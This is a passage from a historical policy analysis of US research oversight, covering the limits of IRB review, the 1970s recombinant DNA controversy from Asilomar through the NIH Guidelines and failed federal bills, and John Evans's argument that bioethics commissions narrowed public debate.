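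The exclusion was a response to concerns about the 1974 regulations, which asked committees to consider "community attitudes". Critics such as Gray warned in 1977 that a committee might use this wording to block research whose politics it disliked. For example, it could reject a study of crime or intelligence because its members feared the conclusions. The exclusion prevents this, but it also applies to biology.

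Rothstein and Wolf cite a study of 22 countries in which only the United States forbade its review bodies to consider the implications of research for society. The comparison shows that ethics review can work without the ban. It doesn't show how often review bodies in other countries consider these implications, or whether they have ever stopped a dangerous experiment because of them.

### A virus with no human subjects

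Suppose a virologist at an American university wants to alter a bird flu virus to spread more easily between mammals, and to test it in cells and ferrets. An IRB would not review the proposal, because the experiments involve no human subjects as the rules define them. In the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978), the National Commission defined a human subject as a person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information.

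Nobody in this experiment fits the rule's definition of a human subject. The technicians who handle the virus could catch it, but the virologist is not collecting data about them, their families or the people who live near the laboratory. If the original virus came from a patient's sample without a name attached, the patient will usually fall outside the rule too, because it excludes specimens whose source the researcher can't readily identify. The university's biosafety committee may review the proposal under different rules.

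Suppose the virologist later takes blood from 20 volunteers to see whether their antibodies stop the altered virus. An IRB must approve this stage, and its members will ask about consent, privacy and the risks of drawing blood. They are not supposed to weigh the chance that someone will use the published results to make a weapon, since that would be an effect of applying the knowledge. That exclusion doesn't cover an accidental escape, which would result from the research itself. But the criteria for approval concern risks to subjects, and an escape would endanger the volunteers no more than anyone else in the city.

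The proposed National Human Experimentation Board would not have stopped the ferret experiment either. Its supporters designed it to oversee experiments on people, not research on dangerous pathogens, and the competing bills were also designed for human experiments. The Act required the Commission to make a special study of the wider implications of advances in biomedical research and technology, but gave nobody authority to act on the findings.

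### Did the settlement displace a stronger law?

A stronger rule to protect research participants had been proposed, but it was far from passing. The published titles of the Senate hearings list S. 974, S. 878 and S.J. Res. 71, but not S. 934. The Senate drew on the resolution for a study and on S. 2072 when it put together the bill that became the National Research Act. The Board, as Elliott and the National Academies describe it, would also have covered only federally funded research. It would have had much more power than an IRB, but no authority over most private experiments.

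There is good evidence that the department issued its milder regulations to forestall the Board, but little evidence that they helped to defeat it. Capron, Ratnoff and Tropp all connect the regulations with pressure from Congress, as one would expect if the department was trying to head off legislation. None of them quotes a legislator who gave up the Board because of the regulations. Ratnoff did argue for the milder approach herself. She complained that the Tuskegee panel had ignored the guidelines in force at the NIH since 1953, and she preferred their flexibility to ethics "entrapped in statute". But she was a lawyer sympathetic to researchers, and she published after the vote.

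The result was weaker than what Katz and colleagues had asked for. No national body hears appeals or builds a public record of decisions. Instead of no-fault insurance, the Common Rule requires only that researchers tell subjects in riskier studies whether any compensation is available, and there may be none. Capron points out that the Act also covered only one department's research, although both the Board's sponsor and the panel had wanted every federal agency included. In December 1981 the President's Commission recommended common rules for all federal agencies and thought 180 days would be enough to complete them, but they were not completed until June 1991.

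Defenders of the system reply that these are real regulations, that they can stop a study, and that they improved on what came before. The evidence supports them. A survey for 1969 found that 34% of biomedical review committees had never changed or rejected a project. Some years later, a University of Michigan study of 61 institutions for the National Commission found that boards had become much more active in demanding changes. Edgar and Rothman, in *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, describe the IRB as unlike anything else in regulation, but still conclude that it transformed research on human subjects. Even Elliott considers the Act a significant improvement.

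The improvement was uneven. The man in Alabama who thought he had "bad blood" had needed an honest explanation more than a better form, but almost all the changes to consent that the Michigan researchers found were to the forms. The revised forms were no more complete or easier to read than the others.

Other forces would probably have defeated the Board even if the department had written no regulations. Researchers preferred local review, and most of the 500 or so institutions that later came under the Act already had committees of some kind. The medical profession opposed a central regulator, and the National Academies say only that the Board did not attract enough support. The regulations seem to have mattered more to the second choice, whether the new commission would make rules or only recommend them. The charge of substitution is plausible on that narrower point, and it would apply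 mainly to the department.

Professional bioethicists are much less likely to have been responsible for the choice of local committees over a national regulator. The field was small in 1973, and the National Commission, which included one professor of bioethics, did not exist until Congress had already made its choice. Two ethics bodies, the Tuskegee panel and the National Commission, asked for more legislation than Congress would pass. The Commission preferred local boards to a national one because local members knew the conditions of the research, but it also wanted a statute behind them. In 1978 it recommended that Congress extend federal rules to all human research at any institution that took federal money for health care or health research, including privately funded studies. Congress never acted on this recommendation.

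When HHS revised the Common Rule, it first proposed covering privately funded studies, but it kept the old limit in the final version of 2017. Rothstein and Wolf concede that the wider rule might have exceeded the authority Congress gave in 1974, but they add that HHS never asked Congress for more.

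## Recombinant DNA: guidelines in place of a statute, 1973 to 1982

HHS's predecessor, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), asked Congress for authority over recombinant DNA work in privately funded laboratories, and in early 1977 most of those involved expected Congress to grant it. Committees in both chambers approved bills, prominent molecular biologists urged Congress to pass a federal law, and the director of the NIH endorsed one. Congress passed no law, and guidelines attached to grants governed the field instead. If voluntary rules ever took the place of an American statute on hazardous biology, they most likely did so here.

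### How scientists came to regulate themselves

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described her plans to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. She hoped to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the NIH during the controversy that followed, so he was well informed but not neutral.

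Two years later the technique had become much easier. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cut DNA and left "sticky" ends, which would join to any other DNA cut the same way. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee of leading molecular biologists. They published their advice in July 1974.

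The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The committee also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. It could not punish anyone who carried on, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was universally observed.

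The meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, 90 of them American, and Berg made the final decisions on invitations. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of people. On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin described the lawsuits that might follow an accident, and suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the scientists' experiments. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. The next day the conference agreed to end the pause and resume most research under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against. A day later the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory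 Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

Fear of outside control clearly influenced the last night's work, but it doesn't explain why Berg had postponed his own experiment in 1971, when no legislator had shown any interest. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, one of the dissenters, feared that strict voluntary rules would make a law more likely, and he warned the conference about its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Commercial motives were also present. Yi (2025) points out in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew about it.

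### The NIH Guidelines

The RAC spent its first year turning the Asilomar statement into detailed rules, and the NIH released them on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, each type of permitted experiment had two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

The laboratory ratings ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice in microbiology, and P2 added a few precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets. A P3 laboratory had to be under negative air pressure so that air flowed in and not out. P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, like laboratories that handled the most dangerous known pathogens.

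The biological ratings used an idea Sydney Brenner had promoted at Asilomar, of working with organisms too feeble to survive an escape. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a version of K-12 weakened so that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same kind of strain, with its safety confirmed by feeding it to animals. The guidelines also prohibited some experiments outright.

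A researcher who broke these rules risked losing NIH money. The other two federal agencies then supporting such research, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, adopted the guidelines for the work they funded. A company using its own money could ignore them.

Fredrickson had chosen this arrangement deliberately. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, he preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and because the NIH could revise them as knowledge improved. He also thought the RAC was the only new body the field needed.

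### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

On the day the NIH released the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was holding a heated, televised debate about banning recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the campaign for the ban. That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months, and asked a board of citizens to study the question. The board recommended allowing research that followed the NIH guidelines. In February 1977 the council agreed and made the guidelines a city ordinance, as Victor McElheny, who had covered Asilomar for the *New York Times*, recalled in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*.

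Cambridge passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA research, although the National Library of Medicine's account of Berg's career says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law. Voluntary rules plainly made the ordinance easier to write, because scientists had already written safety standards and the citizens' board did not have to invent them. As a check on the universities, the city added a biohazards committee whose decisions needed the approval of city officials.

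Scientists at Harvard resented the months of delay. Workers in one laboratory said a team in California had made a discovery they could have pursued themselves. The biologist Thomas Maniatis took his work to Cold Spring Harbor, and a new company, Biogen, put its first major laboratory in Geneva when investors feared a patchwork of local rules. The ordinance added little to what the NIH already required of the universities, but they were alarmed that the next town might require more. This gave many scientists a reason to want a federal law.

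### The bills

In November 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned HEW to make the guidelines binding on everyone. They argued that an experiment was just as dangerous when a company paid for it. A committee of about 25 federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, was already examining whether existing law would allow this.

Fredrickson (1977), in *An overview of the role of NIH and other Federal Agencies*, told an audience at the National Academy of Sciences that his committee had concluded that no combination of existing laws clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. The workplace safety law did not cover self-employed people, and the law on toxic chemicals exempted small quantities used in research. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act let HEW control communicable diseases, but using it would have required the government to assume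 that recombinant organisms caused such diseases in people. Agency lawyers agreed that the president could not fill the gap by executive order, because an order could not reach unfunded laboratories without a statute behind it. Fredrickson added that the NIH did not want to become a regulator, and that it should not inspect and punish people under standards it had helped to write.

On 1 April 1977 Senator Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, S. 1217. Under it, HEW would license laboratories, register projects and send inspectors, with the NIH guidelines as the first standards. HEW's patent counsel, Norman Latker, warned universities in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that the bill set a precedent by requiring researchers to register projects before starting them, whether or not the projects had public money.

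Kennedy wanted more public control than the administration had proposed. By July his committee had rewritten the bill to create a National Recombinant DNA Regulation Commission, with 11 members appointed by the president. Six had to be people who had never worked professionally in biological research. The commission would set safety standards, license laboratories and inspect them. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* gives an estimated cost of $3.6 million for the first year, including 50 inspectors. The committee did not want HEW in charge because the NIH, part of HEW, paid for much of the research. The Tuskegee panel had given almost the same reason in 1973 for putting its proposed board outside the department.

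The House preferred to leave the Secretary of HEW in charge, with advice from a 17-member committee. Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* reported that one of the two bills allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day and the other fines of up to $50,000. There were many rival proposals. In May 1977 the Harvard Crimson's *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire* counted three bills before the Senate committee and four before a House subcommittee. By the end of the decade the total had reached about 16.

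When these bills stalled, House staff tried a simpler one. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum Burke Zimmerman wrote after talks with the administration in December 1977, set out the new bill. Zimmerman had joined the staff of the House health subcommittee from the Environmental Defense Fund, where he had signed the 1976 petition. His bill would have applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to all public and private work for two years. HEW could inspect laboratories or delegate most inspections to local committees. It could suspend its own grants to violators, ask a court for an injunction, or impose a civil penalty of $5,000, which was meant for laboratories without federal grants.

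The bill also let HEW revise the standards by regulation and exempt harmless work by order, without a long public procedure. A separate commission would study genetic manipulation more widely but would not regulate it, and Congress would decide before the two years were up whether to continue. Fredrickson personally called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed" for national standards, though the administration had not yet taken a position.

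| Measure | Who would apply the rules | Laboratories covered | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | NIH and local committees | Those with money from the NIH or another agency that adopted them | Loss of funding |
| S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | HEW, through licences and inspection | All | Included loss of licence |
| Senate committee version, July 1977 | Independent commission with a lay majority | All | Fines and loss of licence |
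| House bill, summer 1977 | HEW, with an advisory committee | All | Fines |
| Interim bill, 1978 | HEW, with local committees | All, for two years | Loss of HEW grants, $5,000 penalty, injunction |

### Why Congress passed nothing

Some scientists at first supported federal legislation. In March 1977 Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who had helped call the moratorium, surprised himself by pleading for a federal law. He thought that different rules in every city would lead to chaos and hypocrisy. In a letter to Kennedy in April, Lederberg (1977) proposed that federal law override local law on hazards to the whole nation, while towns kept control over local burdens.

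The scientists' attitude changed when they saw Kennedy's proposed commission. That summer 277 participants at two scientific conferences signed protests, and leaders of more than two dozen scientific societies agreed on principles for an acceptable law. They wanted HEW to have the authority and local committees, with researchers well represented, to do much of the work. The House bill met most of these demands, so the scientists' main objection was to an independent commission that biologists would not control. Still, delay suited them. "We hope they won't take the bill up so it can fester awhile," a university lobbyist told Fields.

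In late September Kennedy withdrew his support from his own bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) attributed this to a campaign by researchers who had "barraged the press and Congress" with evidence of safety. The article was hostile to the researchers and may have exaggerated their power. It also reported that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers by objecting, and quoted the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who had dropped out of the dispute under pressure. Legislators may therefore have thought the profession was more united than it was.

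Scientists also helped stop a state law. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, and McElheny says Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it only after furious lobbying by Zinder and others. Carey cited academic freedom, a reason that would have applied even without the NIH guidelines.

The evidence of safety was useful to lobbyists, but it also had scientific substance. In the summer of 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA into *E. coli* K-12 could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. They heard about tests on human volunteers which suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, who in 1974 had wanted stricter rules than the moratorium proposed, reported success in making a crippled strain. These findings did not settle the risks of other organisms, but K-12 was the field's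 standard strain and the source of much of the original alarm, so they removed a good part of the case for a new commission. They also arrived about two months before Kennedy retreated. Because the lobbyists argued mainly from this evidence, its effect can't really be separated from that of the lobbying.

The 1978 bill had answered most of the scientists' objections, but it faced a dispute over local rules. Universities wanted federal law to override them, while environmental groups wanted towns to be free to set stricter ones. Zimmerman's compromise allowed a local rule only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment. He predicted that this would be the most contested section of the bill.

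Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* described the fight in June 1978. Harvard and two other universities had formed Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override of local rules in an earlier House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. The committee chairman, Harley Staggers, then invited a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Paul Rogers, who chaired the health subcommittee, produced an alternative with a strong override, and Staggers accepted it. The House committee had approved a bill by June. In the Senate, however, Kennedy defended towns' right to set stricter rules, and aides told Chira that no bill was likely to pass there without some form of override.

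McElheny blames the bill's death partly on animosity between the two House chairmen. The Harvard draft affair suggests that they did not cooperate smoothly, and their rivalry may have delayed the House in 1977, but it cannot explain much of what happened after they agreed on a text. Zimmerman gave a more mundane explanation for the first year's failure. He said the bills were so detailed that members proposed a mass of procedural amendments, and that many scientists misunderstood how administrative law worked. He had written a simpler bill and so had an interest in blaming complexity, but members did propose those amendments.

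By late 1977, some of the scientists who had called the 1974 moratorium were drafting a statement against both chambers' bills, and pointed out that researchers already followed guidelines stricter than the evidence justified. This is the argument one would expect if guidelines were displacing a law. Yet one ending they considered for the statement proposed using HEW's existing powers to make everyone comply. The National Library of Medicine says that some members of Congress trusted scientists to regulate their own work, but it doesn't name any member who changed sides for that reason.

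The guidelines also helped the bills' supporters. Zimmerman wrote that nobody in the negotiations had disputed using the NIH guidelines as the safety standard, which spared Congress the hardest technical work. The bills' sponsors knew exactly whom the guidelines did not cover and introduced their bills for that reason, unlike the people in the nudge experiments, who overestimated the milder measure.

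All three quantities in the model of forestalling made the bills less likely to pass. The Falmouth findings reduced the harm that people expected a law to prevent. The guidelines already covered most of the research, since Fredrickson estimated in 1977 that federal agencies accounted for at least 90% of it. The dispute over whether federal law should override local law made any bill hard to pass. The guidelines probably made it easier for Congress to give up, but the override dispute looks like the more immediate cause in 1978, and the new evidence the deeper one.

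HEW could perhaps have acted without Congress. In early 1977 its lawyers doubted that section 361 gave it enough authority. According to Zimmerman, a further review that winter concluded that the section was legally adequate, but many officials feared setting a precedent for regulating other activities. In May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson asked the department to consider using it anyway. HEW replied that its secretary might exceed his authority by doing so, and that it preferred a new law.

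### Enforcement without a statute

Local biohazard committees, the forerunners of today's institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), handled routine enforcement. A researcher described the planned experiment, and the committee checked whether the laboratory and organism met the required ratings. At first the NIH also had to approve the work before it started. Under changes proposed in 1978, a committee could let an experiment begin before the NIH reviewed it. Harvard's safety officer called the double review "a phenomenal waste of time and paper". Critics doubted that local committees were objective enough to hold so much power, and an NIH officer said it was difficult, if not impossible, to stop research already under way.

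One of Harvard's committees had six voting members: an undergraduate, a graduate student, a postdoctoral fellow, a laboratory employee, a faculty scientist and someone from the community. The group was more varied than an ordinary panel of experts, but the university employed or taught all but one of them. Zimmerman told Chira that local committees were vulnerable to pressure from their institutions and approved at least 60% of projects. The approval rate proves little by itself, because a good committee may approve most of what careful researchers propose.

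In 1977 someone accused Charles Thomas of Harvard of doing experiments that required a more secure laboratory than his. The university reported the matter only after a local citizen had complained to the NIH. Investigators later found that Thomas had essentially followed the safety rules but had begun without NIH approval. The local committee had failed to catch the missing approval, which is about the easiest violation to detect. Yi also cites a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene, as a sign that commercial competition was straining the system.

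The best-known penalty came in 1980. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, using recombinant DNA. He carried out the experiments in Israel and Italy without authorisation. An NIH panel found that he had violated both the DNA guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, tells the story in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Fredrickson imposed the "rather harsh" penalties the panel recommended. They affected Cline's existing grants and restricted his chances of new ones for three years.

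For a scientist whose career depended on NIH grants, the agency's sanction was probably worse than the $5,000 penalty in the 1978 bill. It also applied to conduct abroad, where American laboratory inspectors could not have gone. But it worked only because Cline had grants, and the NIH would have had nothing to take away from a doctor with private backing.

Companies complied with the guidelines voluntarily. From about 1980 the RAC wrote safety advice for large-scale production and reviewed proposals that firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly chose to submit, sometimes in closed session to protect trade secrets. The National Library of Medicine says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies had compelled private laboratories to obey the guidelines. This is hard to reconcile with the 1977 finding that existing law did not clearly cover such laboratories, or with Chira's report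 a year later that industry could experiment without any imposed restrictions. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) likewise describes the guidelines as a condition of funding that others followed by choice. Firms had good reasons to comply, since the rules were becoming looser and RAC approval reassured the public about a new industry.

The NIH eased the guidelines substantially in January 1979, especially for work with *E. coli*, and gave institutions more responsibility for enforcing them. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, had already said that Fredrickson wanted the changes approved before a law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied this and said that the proposals were older than the bills then pending. King's charge made sense because the 1978 bill would have adopted whatever safety rules the NIH had in force, so relaxing the guidelines first would also have relaxed the law.

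At about the same time, the Secretary of HEW, Joseph Califano, added more members of the public to the RAC, and a former congressman, Ray Thornton, became its chairman. Fredrickson accepted this reluctantly but came to believe it had eased political tension. Walters describes the outcome as an implicit "new social compact", in which the broader committee was allowed to keep overseeing the field. The reform came too late to explain why the bills of 1977 and 1978 failed, but it may well have reduced the demand for another attempt, since it gave Kennedy's supporters some of the lay influence they had wanted. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's own organisers proposed abolishing the RAC and making the guidelines wholly voluntary. The NIH kept both the committee and the guidelines, but by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. The RAC later turned to gene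 therapy.

### Was the missing statute a loss?

The feared hazards did not appear. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most such work no longer needed regulation. They said one benefit of the scientists' caution was that "restrictive national legislation was avoided". On this view, it was fortunate that Congress failed to pass a law, because a permanent commission with licences and inspectors might have spent years policing a danger that did not exist. It might also have found it hard to admit that the danger was not real.

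The argument is stronger against Kennedy's commission than against the 1978 bill, which would have expired after two years and let HEW exempt harmless work immediately. The guidelines were not especially easy to change either. Walters notes that the 1976 version had no clear revision procedure, and that by early 1979 Maxine Singer, an early advocate of caution, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too slowly. He estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most. A good outcome also does not show that leaving companies uncovered was sensible at the time, because if one of the early fears had been justified, a private laboratory could have caused the same accident as a university.

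The more lasting drawback was that private research fell outside the rules. That mattered little while the government paid for nearly all research, but private spending grew quickly. According to figures Walters quotes, federal agencies spent $6.8 billion on health-related research and development in 1986, and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 federal agencies spent $13.4 billion and industry spent $18.6 billion. Only part of this money went to recombinant DNA, but a rule that depends on federal grants covers a shrinking share of research when private spending grows faster.

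By the four tests, the charge of substitution is better supported here than it was in 1974. A binding rule was certainly available, with committee approval and the administration's support in principle. The guidelines were narrower than the bills and gave the government no power to fine or inspect private laboratories, although the precautions were the same. There is some evidence that the guidelines helped to stop the bills, but it is mostly indirect. It consists of scientists' arguments, Fredrickson's preference for guidelines, and the ease with which Congress let the matter drop. Fredrickson also endorsed the 1978 bill, which suggests he was not simply using the guidelines to block a law. On the remaining test, other causes might well have been enough to stop the bills. Without guidelines, though, Congress would have felt more pressure to act in 1976, when people knew least about the risks,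 and might have passed a law before the evidence from Falmouth arrived. The guidelines therefore most plausibly made it safe for Congress to wait, and the case for a law weakened in the meantime.

Bioethicists had little to do with the choice of guidelines over a statute. Molecular biologists called the moratorium, ran Asilomar and did most of the lobbying, and the physician who headed the NIH managed the compromise. Among bioethicists, Walters took part in the public review of the draft guidelines in 1976, and Daniel Callahan of the Hastings Center spoke at the Academy's forum in 1977. At Asilomar, the participants closest to bioethics were lawyers. Harold Green, a trustee of the Hastings Center, praised the scientists for their moratorium but told them that the government would ultimately decide policy. Alexander Capron, Katz's co-author, told them that some regulation was necessary and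 that public bodies would insist on a say.

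## Who frames the question: commissions, bioethicists and the narrowing of debate

An ethics body can also weaken the law without defeating a bill, by changing what people argue about. If a commission spends two years on how patients should consent to a new treatment, legislators will hear many proposals about consent. They are less likely to hear a proposal to ban the treatment, because nobody has worked one out. This influence is harder to detect than the lobbying of 1977. The first test for substitution is whether a binding rule was under consideration, and a narrow debate may be why none was. But researchers can still check who set the agenda, what they left out, and whether laws on the missing subjects came later.

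### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers had confined their meeting to laboratory safety, and they enforced the limit. Roger Dworkin, the lawyer whose talk about lawsuits had alarmed the scientists, gave an eyewitness account in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). According to Dworkin, policy had a short slot on the first afternoon and one session on the third night, when three speakers had 20 minutes each. If someone asked about policy at another time, the chair ignored the question or ruled it out of order. The one policy point scientists kept making was that they had to avoid outside control.

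On the last morning the participants received a 2,500-word statement at 8.30 and had to adopt it by noon. When people asked for more time to settle the wording, they were told that the statement was not a "legal" document. Nobody raised the possibility of not doing the research at all. The scientists most opposed to it had stayed away and sent an open letter.

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2015, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, and her co-authors Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut list more omissions. The organisers explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics. The participants hardly mentioned ecology and did not discuss patents, industrial production or the effects on farmers. They also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably. Despite the exclusion of ethics, Daniel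 Singer, a vice president of the Hastings Center and the husband of one of the organisers, used his 20 minutes to talk about ethics in policymaking.

Jasanoff and colleagues think these omissions had lasting effects. In the 1980s the Reagan administration decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and leave the process largely alone, a decision they see as an extension of Asilomar's narrow view of risk. US agencies then approved modified crops with little public deliberation, and activists had to sue to obtain environmental reviews that the law already required. The lawsuits are good evidence that officials neglected the subject but weaker evidence that Asilomar was the cause, since an administration opposed to new regulation might have made the same choice without Asilomar.

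Congress eventually passed laws on some of the subjects missing from Asilomar's agenda, though their omission may have delayed those laws. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it set criminal penalties for misusing dangerous organisms, and since 2016 it has effectively banned using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

Experts usually get to set the agenda because people believe that law cannot keep up with science, a belief Dworkin stated at the start of his article. If legislatures always learn of a discovery late, it seems natural to let scientists define the problem and legislators respond. But Dworkin also doubted that any policy forum could meet earlier in the life of a technology than Asilomar had, and he thought that even the experts at Asilomar met too late to ask whether the research should happen. Legislators were not especially slow, either. Within a year of the NIH guidelines,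 Cambridge had its ordinance and Congress had the administration's bill.

Few people at Asilomar could have defined the problem differently. Harold Green, the lawyer who spoke on the first afternoon, recalled in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* (1990) that a young molecular biologist read his name badge, learned that he taught law and asked, "What are you doing here?" Senator Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

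Scientists have since cited Asilomar as a model, most prominently in 2015, when some of its organisers proposed a moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. Jasanoff and colleagues call this model "Asilomar-in-memory", a flattering story in which researchers earned the public's trust by restraining themselves. They reply that trust took decades to build and required new layers of oversight. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but produces distrust in the long run. The main example of such distrust is opposition to genetically modified crops, but it was fiercest outside the United States, so it is hard to blame on an American meeting. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, the historian Luis Campos describes a competing memory among scientists, of Asilomar as a needless disruption of good research.

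Campos led the organisation of an anniversary meeting in 2025 that tried to correct the faults of the first. Its 300 participants came from 25 countries and included artists, social scientists and Indigenous organisations, and its subjects ranged from bioweapons to AI. It produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only 10% of participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) points out that the scientists of 1975 made a promise, which the NIH could turn into rules, whereas the entreaties commit their signatories to nothing and ask other people to act. The contrast goes a little too far, because governments can also act on requests, as when the administration's bill proposed much of what environmental groups had asked for in their 1976 petition. Still, the comparison suggests that a narrow agenda makes it easier to agree on a rule, so critics who want both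 a broad debate and a firm rule may have to choose which comes first.

### Evans's argument

Bioethicists were marginal at Asilomar, but the sociologist John Evans gives them a central part in what followed. Evans (2001), in *Playing God?*, contends that Americans stopped debating whether to pursue human genetic engineering and began debating only how. The argument has five steps:

1. In the 1950s and early 1960s scientists led the discussion and promoted goals of their own, including the improvement of the human species.
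2. From the mid-1960s theologians challenged those goals and alarmed the public.
3. Legislators considered laws to limit some kinds of genetic research.
4. Scientists retreated to the modest goal of relieving disease, lobbied against regulation, and steered the subject to government advisory commissions, which had little power.
5. Bioethicists joined the commissions and debated which techniques best served a few goals that everyone already accepted.

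Evans calls a debate "thick" if it covers ends and means together, and "thin" if it takes the ends for granted. In a thick debate about altering embryos, people might ask whether choosing a child's traits is compatible with what parents owe their children. In a thin one, they would assume that the purpose is to prevent disease and ask whether altering embryos does so more safely than the alternatives. The accepted ends were autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice, the principles of the leading bioethics textbook.

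An article by the bioethicist John Fletcher and the gene-therapy researcher W. French Anderson fits the description of a thin argument. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, they based the case for heritable gene therapy on beneficence and non-maleficence, which they said create "imperatives to relieve and prevent basic causes of human suffering". This reasoning did not require them to consider what other purposes heritable genetic changes might serve.

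In *What is Bioethics?*, Evans attributes the success of this kind of reasoning to the state, which became a "consumer" of bioethics in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans rejects the idea that it was bound to win as societies modernised. The state's role is a plausible explanation, because an official who has to justify a decision to people of many faiths can use a short list of shared principles more easily than a theory of human nature.

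Evans's main evidence is a study of who cited whom in the literature on human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995. Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, gives the end date as 1974, but the book's full title in the history of science catalogue IsisCB gives 1995, as do two other reviewers, the philosopher Juho Ritola, in *Playing God?*, and Lammers (2002), in *Squelching moral debate*. Evans divided these years into four periods with roughly equal numbers of publications, and studied the government commission of the early 1980s separately.

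Citations can show that theologians lost influence over other writers, but not why a legislator gave up on a law. The third and fourth steps, which matter most to the charge that bioethics took the place of binding rules, depend instead on evidence about lobbying and legislation.

Wolpe, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, admired the book but thought Evans had defined "bioethicist" to fit his thesis. Evans classified people who argued about ultimate ends as something else, which made it true by definition that bioethicists don't argue about them. His definition excluded Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, whom most bioethicists regard as founders of their field, and Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council.

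Wolpe found that the commissions' reports also discuss human dignity and the purposes of science, in language much like that of the Nuremberg Code. This weakens a reply Evans could make, that his subject is the commissions and not what bioethicists write elsewhere. Theologians also still had some audience, though the commissions did not necessarily act on what they heard. *The societal opportunities and challenges of genome editing* recounts that when the National Bioethics Advisory Commission considered cloning in 1997, it heard a Protestant theologian and a Catholic priest argue that God sets limits on human freedom over nature.

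Wolpe also suggests that commissions may be right not to address ultimate ends. In a liberal democracy, he argues, people should debate these ends in newspapers, in churches and at work, and a government body should not settle them. This is a serious defence, but it assumes that the wider debate reaches somebody with power. Lammers describes legislators who feared getting involved, doubted their own expertise and referred the difficult questions to commissions. If the commissions then declined to discuss ends, no public body discussed them.

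Ritola argues that "playing God" is hard to define in a way that forbids genetic engineering without also forbidding ordinary medicine. Some thick arguments may therefore have lost influence because they were weak, whatever scientists did to avoid them.

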